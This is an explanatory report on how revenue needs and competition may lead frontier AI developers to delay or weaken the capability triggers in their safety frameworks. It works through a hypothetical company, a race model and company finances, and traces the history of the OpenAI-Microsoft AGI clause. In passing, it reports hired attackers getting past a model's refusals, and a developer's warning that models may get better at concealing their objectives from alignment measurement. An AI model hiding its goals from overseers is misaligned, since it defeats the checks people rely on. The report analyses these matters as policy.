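# Commercial pressure and capability triggers at frontier AI developers

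## What a capability trigger is and how one can fail

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several have promised to follow special rules once their models can do certain dangerous things, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability trigger is a rule of this kind, in which reaching a stated level of AI capability creates a stated duty, such as a stronger safeguard, a pause in training, or a change in a business partner's rights. A trigger tends to take effect when a company has just finished an expensive model and wants to sell it, so the need for revenue or the fear of rivals could lead developers to delay or weaken their triggers.

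Capability triggers are usually conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives roughly this form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be ready, and the developer will wait if they are not.

An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates the steps from test to decision. Larkfield sells access to a chatbot and has published one rule. If a model would give someone with basic scientific training a substantial chance of producing a known pathogen, Larkfield will not release it until a hired team of attackers has tried and failed to get that help from it.

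In March Larkfield finishes a new model. Its staff first ask it a few hundred written questions about laboratory work. This test is cheap and much easier than the real task, so a low score would clear the model but a high score would be inconclusive. The model outscores the company's own biologists. Larkfield therefore pays for a slower study, in which forty science graduates attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. Twenty can consult the model, and the other twenty have only a search engine. Larkfield wrote down beforehand that it would treat the threshold as crossed if the graduates with the model succeeded at twice the rate of the others. Twelve succeed with the model and five without it, a ratio of 2.4. The safety committee reports a crossing, and the chief executive agrees. The attackers then get past the model's refusals in two days. Larkfield cancels its April launch, spends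 two months building filters, and releases the model in June, after a second team of attackers has given up.

Both tests resemble ones that the Carnegie Endowment describes. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use written questions and harmless stand-ins instead.

### The five parts

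Larkfield's rule needs a threshold, a measurement, someone who decides, a required action, and a procedure for changing the rule.

The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the trigger should fire. A developer could instead set the threshold by computing power or estimated risk. For biological dangers, most developers that publish such rules use capability. It tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

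The wording of thresholds varies widely, as the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The word "meaningful" leaves room for disagreement. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses a numerical threshold. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy. This threshold leaves less room for disagreement, but it measures programming skill rather than the dangerous abilities people worry about.

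Capabilities are hard to measure because a model can often do more than a test reveals. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it too few tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Tests also overstate a model's capabilities when it has memorised the answers. A developer can guard against missed capabilities with a buffer, so that the trigger fires once tests put the model near the threshold. The developer also has to choose when to test. Microsoft, for instance, runs a first check during training, another before release, and further ones at least every six months.

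Among the policies METR compares, those that say who makes the final decision all assign it to a person or body inside the company, though outsiders may test, advise or audit. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. At the Korean internet company Naver, the board or its risk committee decides, and at the Canadian developer Cohere, the chief scientist does.

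The required action can range from an extra filter to a halt. OpenAI's High threshold requires safeguards before release. Its more severe Critical threshold also requires them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous capabilities. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready, and it is the most expensive action a trigger can require.

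Another part of a capability trigger is the procedure for revising it. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), in which METR (then ARC Evals) set out the idea, lists limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability as the components of a good policy. It covers revision under accountability, where it warns against changing the policy in a "rushed or opaque way". Revision should be a separate component, because a company can run every test honestly, leave the decision with the same people, and still change what the result obliges it to do.

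### Contracts, company frameworks and laws

Triggers differ in where they come from, and this affects who can object when one fails to fire.

Some capability triggers are written into contracts. The best-known is the clause under which Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. The other party to a contract has money at stake and can go to court.

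Most triggers are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. The company writes the rule, applies it and may amend it. Outsiders can complain, but the framework alone gives them little other recourse.

Laws are the third source, and they overlap with the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves them to define the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government the means to check their claims. A voluntary promise can therefore acquire legal force in wording the company chose.

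### Safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. A month later, the British government published a list of good practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's policy against that list. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in 2024.

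Companies across the industry committed to the idea at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Google, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

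*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, is voluntary but fairly specific. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to say what it would do on reaching them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. It also agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to explain publicly any later change in its approach. Signatories could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so a company can keep its Seoul commitments without having a capability trigger.

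METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. Its December 2025 edition, the latest full count, also covered twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number at twelve or more. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no such framework, while IBM and Samsung had published related documents that fell short of a framework for severe risks from frontier models. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, still recommended that four of them publish a full framework: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

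The twelve documents share a label but differ in content. METR found that all of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the text. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without the developer's filters. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for stopping a release, eight state conditions for stopping development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Comparing METR's lists shows that seven of the twelve companies have both a capability threshold and a condition for halting development. These figures describe the texts as they stood in December 2025, but companies revise them. METR's *Published company policies* records nine versions of Anthropic's framework by November 2026, five of them from that year.

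### Five routes around a trigger

Deferring a trigger means delaying when it fires, by postponing either the system or the finding that the system has crossed the threshold. Diluting a trigger means weakening what it requires, narrowing what it covers, or removing it. Larkfield could have done either in several ways, each with an innocent version that looks much the same from outside.

Larkfield could have decided not to build the system, either by postponing the training run or by removing enough biology from the training data that the capability never appears. Under a safety framework this is hardly a failure, since the rule is meant to keep dangerous models from being built before the safeguards are ready. It is also an unlikely response to commercial pressure, because a company can't earn money from a model it hasn't built. In a contract the incentives can reverse. If a company would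 lose a valuable right by reaching a certain capability, it can keep that right by holding the system back, which makes nobody safer.

Larkfield could also have judged that the threshold had not been crossed. With groups of twenty, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as twelve successes against five, in either direction, about 5.4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). That is just above the customary 5% cut-off, so a committee under pressure to launch in April could, with some statistical justification, call the result inconclusive and order a larger study for the autumn. It could get a similar outcome more quietly by testing with weak prompts and few tools. The Carnegie Endowment warns that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability entirely, so any finding of "not crossed" involves accepting some doubt. How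 the rule resolves that doubt matters, because a rule that fires unless the developer can make a good case for safety will fire much earlier than one that requires proof of danger.

A third possibility is to declare the product out of scope, which weakens the trigger even if the threshold stays the same. Larkfield could describe the model as an update to last year's, or let only its own staff use it and say that this is not a release. Every framework needs some limits on scope, since no company can run a forty-person laboratory study for each small revision. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates only where capability has jumped unexpectedly. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant public tests than an outside model already found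 to be safely below it. Both provisions are sensible, but someone still has to decide which updates are incremental and which tests are relevant.

The company could also accept that the trigger has fired but lower the required safeguard. Larkfield promised safeguards that attackers could not defeat, but it could settle for ones that take a week to defeat. Sometimes a substitute is as good as the original. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed interim measures that were quicker or simpler to put in place, provided they gave the same level of assurance as the standard they replaced.

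A marginal-risk clause goes further by letting a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous system without them. The reasoning is that restraint does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere, and that it sends customers to the less careful company. METR proposed a related exception in 2023 for cases where the risk from other developers' continued scaling had become unacceptably high. Under that proposal, the developer would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Without conditions like these, the developer judges for itself how dangerous a rival's system is, and two developers with such clauses could each cite the other to justify lowering their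 safeguards.

Finally, Larkfield could rewrite or delete the rule. Suppose that in late March it raises the threshold from twice the success rate to three times. The ratio of 2.4 now falls short, and the April launch goes ahead without anyone having misreported anything. But revising a rule is not suspect in itself. The tests of 2023 were crude, and Anthropic predicted from the start that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. Magic's policy provides for raising its threshold as public evidence accumulates that more capable models are safe. To tell whether a change corrects a rule or weakens it, one has to look at whether the company cites new evidence, whether it publishes the change before relying on it, and above all whether the old threshold was blocking a finished model. Larkfield's change would be much less suspect if it had come in January, before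 anyone had run the study.

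## Why revenue and competition might weaken these triggers

People who expect commercial pressure to undermine capability triggers make one of two arguments. The avoidance argument is that a developer will spend its money on products it can sell soon and avoid building systems that would activate special rules. The dilution argument is that it will build those systems and weaken the rules.

Avoidance is plausible mainly under contracts, where a company can lose a valuable right by crossing a threshold. Under safety frameworks, dilution is the likelier danger, because dangerous capabilities mostly come with ones that customers pay for. For example, a model that can find security flaws in a client's software can find them in anyone else's. The leading developers also don't seem to be avoiding dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus that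 Anthropic published before its first public share sale. He concluded that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### The argument from investors

The argument that commercial pressure will weaken these triggers has three premises. Investors and customers pay for training, so a developer that disappoints them may be unable to afford its next model. Delaying a model also helps rivals, who keep releasing theirs while the developer waits. Finally, the developer makes its promise years before keeping it would hurt the business, when the dangerous model is still hypothetical.

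Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht built mainly on the first premise in July 2024. They argued that staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only big technology companies and very large investors can finance it. Those backers will not spend billions on a model that its developer might withhold for reasons beyond legal risk, because they would do better to fund a less scrupulous rival. So even a company founded to pursue safety has to act like a profit-maximiser. Since nobody outside the company can enforce its safety framework, the framework lasts only as long as management wants it to. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Hermle and Leicht's prediction that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

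Hermle and Leicht wrote that profit and safety do not always conflict, because safe and reliable AI is often the best product to sell, although a company racing to be first might find larger risks worth taking. They saw a more serious conflict over outside constraints such as regulation, which they expected companies to resist or shape in their own favour. They also did not think public criticism would hold companies to their word, because Meta had published no framework at the time and its business had not visibly suffered. Meta has since published one, though publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

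Their argument is weakest where it moves from investors' leverage to forced profit-maximising. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders control just over half the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force a launch, but they can pay less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might do so because of the company's public-benefit status. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Investors' leverage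 therefore works through the price of capital, which leaves management some room to refuse.

### The race model

The second premise is that a developer who delays falls behind competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates all of the companies' frameworks, mathematically models how much safety a team would give up to avoid losing a race to build the first powerful AI.

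In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

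Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety.

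When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams starting from total safety each gain by cutting it. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. This adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk subtracts only 0.005. Both teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster reaches 50%. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), neither gains by cutting safety at all.

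The most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. Suppose that skill counts for twice as much as before (*μ* = 2), with two fully hostile teams. If they know nothing about capabilities, they take every precaution and the risk is zero. If each learns its own capability, the formulas give a risk of 33%, because a team that finds it is weak will take fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the risk is 42%. This is awkward for safety frameworks, which have developers measure what their models can do and often publish the results. However, the formulas leave out any protective effect of information, and real tests also reveal dangers that a developer could then fix.

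Other assumptions also fit frontier developers poorly. The model has a single prize and a single finishing line, but real companies release new systems every few months, and several sell at once. A company that is two months late loses some sales but can still compete. The model also has no customers who prefer a careful supplier, no courts, and no way for a team to make a binding commitment. The percentages above are therefore useless as forecasts. The direction of the effects is more believable: hostility between teams reduces safety, adding teams usually does too, and an agreement between teams could restore it.

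Company staff describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no single developer could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". This is evidence of what staff believe, though the belief is also convenient for them.

### A worked example

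A race between developers explains why a company would cut back on safety, but not why it would promise safety in the first place. Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the pathogen rule, can gain both from promising safety and from cutting back on it.

Suppose publishing the rule is worth $300 million to Larkfield because it earns customers' trust and attracts recruits who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Its managers think there is a 10% chance that the rule will ever block a launch. If it does, they expect to lose $2 billion, mostly from customers who switch to a rival during the delay. The expected cost is therefore $200 million, so publishing the rule leaves Larkfield $100 million ahead on average, even if it intends to comply.

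Three years later, the 10% chance comes true and the rule blocks a launch. Larkfield has already received the $300 million, and keeping its promise would now cost it $2 billion. Keeping it makes financial sense only if breaking it would cost more than that in lost customers, lost staff and lawsuits. If breaking it would cost $500 million, Larkfield saves $1.5 billion by doing so, even if everyone involved meant the promise when they made it.

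A company that expects to break its promise has even more reason to sign. It risks only 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, so signing leaves it $250 million ahead instead of $100 million. Customers and recruits who work this out should value the promise at much less than $300 million, unless something makes breaking it expensive.

The temptation to rewrite the rule also begins before the trigger fires, because the chance that the rule will bind rises as Larkfield's models improve. At a 50% chance, keeping the rule has an expected cost of $1 billion, so any rewrite that would cost the company less than that in lost trust looks profitable. A rewrite in January, before anyone has run the study, could therefore still have a commercial motive, although it is less suspect than one in March.

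Now suppose that the same rule binds Larkfield's rivals. Its customers have nowhere better to go, and a delay costs $400 million.

| | Rivals free to launch | Rivals bound too |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay if the rule binds | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Expected cost at signing, with a 10% chance | $200 million | $40 million |
| Gain from signing and keeping the promise | $100 million | $260 million |
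| Cheaper choice if breaking the promise costs $500 million | Break it | Keep it |

Larkfield's managers, values and reputation are the same in both columns. A law could produce the second column by binding every developer, or it could leave rivals alone and make it more expensive for Larkfield to break its promise. Small fines won't make it much more expensive. California's maximum of $1 million per violation, which Gallagher cites, would add almost nothing to Larkfield's $500 million.

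### The pressure in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash that year, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the valuation and the amount it was asking for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the company's operating loss for the latest quarter as $13.5 billion.

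A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending. It could therefore survive a delay of several months, but a delay could lower the price at which it can sell shares, and it plans to go public in 2027.

The *Journal* partly blamed OpenAI's stalled revenue on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. If $50 billion is 20% below expectations, the shortfall is about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, which gives some idea of what falling behind costs. The figure is rough because the revenue numbers come from anonymous sources and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates them. But the shortfall suggests that customers react within weeks when a rival's model is better.

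Anthropic's finances were much stronger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, citing the company's filings. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) lists an operating loss of only $567 million. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

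Anthropic had also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, equal to 87% of the annualised revenue. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for computing capacity even if it goes unused. During a pause, the company would therefore still owe many of these payments while its revenue stopped growing.

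Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a pause would cost. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter growth at 45% over the previous quarter. If sales had stayed flat, the company would have taken in roughly $5 billion less. That probably overstates the immediate cost of delaying one model by three months, because new models account for only part of the growth and old ones keep selling. But it leaves out later losses from customers who switch and never come back. Larkfield's figure of $2 billion is at least the right order of magnitude.

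The two companies' finances also help to distinguish the effects of revenue needs from those of competition. OpenAI needs outside money, so either pressure could explain a weakened trigger there. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in hand even before the share sale, so fear of losing its lead would better explain any trigger it weakened in late 2026 than a shortage of cash would.

### Forces in the other direction

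In the worked example, the result depends entirely on how much the developer would lose by breaking its promise, and there are reasons to think it could lose a lot.

Safety can attract business customers, who want models that behave predictably, and Morningstar describes it as central to Anthropic's brand. Anthropic leads the market for business customers, but this is weak evidence that safety won them, since many may prefer its models for programming. Customers can also observe only some kinds of safety. A bank will notice if a chatbot leaks its data, but it can't easily tell whether the developer would cancel a launch because of a biology test result.

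A published promise also gives critics something to cite. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the approach, makes this argument but concedes that voluntary promises will probably fall short of what the public should demand. Investors have not obviously punished companies for retreating from such promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it removed its pause commitment and $965 billion by the time it filed its first paperwork for the share sale. The value might have risen faster if Anthropic had kept the commitment, but any penalty was too small to see.

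Staff objections may be harder to ignore, because a developer can't quickly replace its best researchers. In September 2026 an AI researcher accused two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Criticism like this embarrasses a company, but a wave of resignations would harm it far more. However, employees who own shares have a financial reason to want the launch.

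Liability should grow with capability, since a more capable model can do more damage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An uninsured company risks its own value, which is a strong reason for care when that value is $1.5 trillion. But other people bear any damage beyond that value, so the company doesn't factor it into its decisions. Liability therefore deters large accidents better than it deters the worst ones, which are the main reason for capability triggers.

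### Other explanations for a weakened trigger

Commercial pressure is one of at least five reasons a developer might weaken a trigger, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Expensive duties go and cheap ones stay; changes come close to a launch, a funding round or a rival's release | The developer keeps or tightens an expensive duty while rivals are free to launch |
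| The threshold proved hard to measure | Outside testers with nothing to sell report the same difficulty; the developer treats some doubtful cases as crossings | The developer resolves every doubtful case in favour of release |
| The developer learned from experience | It cites specific findings, and some rules become stricter | Every change loosens a rule, and none cites new evidence |
| Government pressure | The change follows an order or threat, and companies that escaped the pressure keep their rules | The change came before the pressure |
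| A sincere belief that pausing alone does not help | The developer supports laws that would bind it along with its rivals, and keeps duties that cost it little ground | It lobbies against such laws, or drops cheap duties along with the expensive ones |

Measurement difficulty and commercial pressure can operate together. Measurement is getting harder. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives. But uncertain results also make it easier for commercial pressure to influence a company's judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that the policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls.

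A government can put commercial pressure on a developer when it is also a customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use its models for every lawful purpose. The dispute concerned limits on use, not capability thresholds, but it showed that a government can make it expensive for a developer to keep a restriction.

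Commercial pressure is hardest to distinguish from a developer's belief that pausing alone achieves nothing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has said that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", but a developer concerned only with revenue could say the same. The claim is more credible if the developer attached this condition to its original promise, years before any model came near the threshold, than if it first raised it when a launch was at stake. How the developer acts when it has a comfortable lead and would lose little by waiting also helps distinguish the two explanations.

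Tech Trenches sets the history of Anthropic's pause commitment beside the company's rising valuation but declines to infer that one caused the other. That caution is right, because revenue, the number of capable rivals, the models' abilities, and the evidence about how well the tests worked all grew between 2023 and 2026. All of them would have strained a rule written in 2023 at about the same time, so dates alone are weak evidence of cause. The most informative cases are those in which a developer had a finished model, rivals were free to launch, and the rule required something expensive.

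## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and gained rights to sell OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. This limit is usually called the AGI clause. The two companies later changed the definition of AGI, the procedure for declaring it and the rights Microsoft would lose, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so the clause was never triggered.

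### The 2019 deal and the turn to products

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon needed more money for computing power than a charity could easily raise. When it announced Microsoft's investment, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license even a pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission.

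OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. It had just created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and it capped the first backers' profits at 100 times their investment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted in an email that the cap would constrain anyone, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. The AGI clause was potentially much stricter than the cap, because it could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable system OpenAI ever built, however little Microsoft had earned by then.

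OpenAI was at first reluctant to build products, but in 2022 the goal that people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before making their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople, released ChatGPT that November, and received the $10 billion in January 2023. Altman later said that at the start "we had no idea we were going to be a product company" (Data Center Dynamics, *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment*).

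Murati's notes are unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure because they connect a revenue target to a specific investment. They concern OpenAI's products, not the AGI clause, but they show how dependent OpenAI had become on Microsoft, the company the clause was supposed to exclude from AGI.

### Who could declare AGI, and what Microsoft would lose

By 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when it had attained AGI. An AGI system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to the wording quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’*. Microsoft would apparently have kept the models it had already licensed but had no claim to the AGI system or its successors.

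Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a similar account at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and a restructuring in 2025 added those rights. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not depend on the clause. An earlier report, The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, conflicts with Nadella's account. It cites an anonymous source who claimed that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. OpenAI's published wording and Nadella's testimony are better evidence, though the companies never published the full contract.

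Microsoft had the most to lose if OpenAI's board declared AGI. It had no seat on that board, but in November 2023 it had considerable influence over who did. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and Microsoft offered to hire him and OpenAI's staff, at a cost it put at about $25 billion. Hundreds of employees said they would go. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board. While negotiating its membership, he asked Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, about particular candidates, and they rejected some. GeekWire likens this to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that he feared losing OpenAI's staff to competitors, and nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that he was thinking about the AGI clause.

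### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI's founding documents left the threshold vague. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 investment announcement instead described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A program that produced expert research in fifty sciences but could not manage a project or run a shop might meet the announcement's description but not the charter's definition.

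In 2023, the companies agreed on a more specific test for AGI. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that their contract counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the report alongside OpenAI's public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to The Decoder's summary, the profit test was added to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

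The figure makes sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed. It is much less suitable as a safety threshold, because Microsoft would keep its licence if OpenAI built a model that could design new pathogens but earned little, or one that could do most office jobs but cost more to run than the workers it replaced.

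The reported test set a profit figure but required only the *ability* to generate it, so OpenAI could perhaps have met it with a forecast. The companies would then have had to argue about prices, running costs and how many years to count. At the time, OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

### Why each side wanted a different answer

OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare AGI early. Fortune (2024) observed that reaching AGI would change everything "to OpenAI's advantage", because the company could keep its best system for itself, sell it through Microsoft's rivals, or charge Microsoft a new price for it. OpenAI would also save money if its payments to Microsoft stopped. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts those payments at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. That is roughly $4 billion on 2025 revenue of just over $20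 billion.

Microsoft had the opposite interest. It had committed $13 billion and built its own products on OpenAI's models, and it reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). The two chief executives also described AGI very differently in public. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test instead. Each man's standard suited his company's interests, though both may have been sincere.

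OpenAI still had good reasons not to use the clause. Declaring AGI would have antagonised its largest backer and probably led to a lawsuit. It would also have made further investment harder to get, and the clause's existence was already doing that. Reuters' *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was discussing removing the clause to unlock future funding. OpenAI was then pushing for data centres that could cost at least $100 billion each, according to Data Center Dynamics. It therefore had more to gain from trading away its right to exclude Microsoft than from exercising it.

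OpenAI would have gained from crossing the AGI threshold and Microsoft would have lost, so this case does not quite match what the avoidance argument predicts. Microsoft didn't control the research, so commercial pressure affected the contract's wording and the procedure for declaring AGI. GeekWire's account of the court documents describes no attempt by either company to postpone AGI by slowing OpenAI's research.

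### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 each company needed something from the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval because the 2019 agreement gave the largest investors a say over major decisions, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the capital. Microsoft wanted protection from a sudden declaration of AGI.

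OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would also last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

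Microsoft no longer risked losing OpenAI's models, but a declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have kept through 2030.

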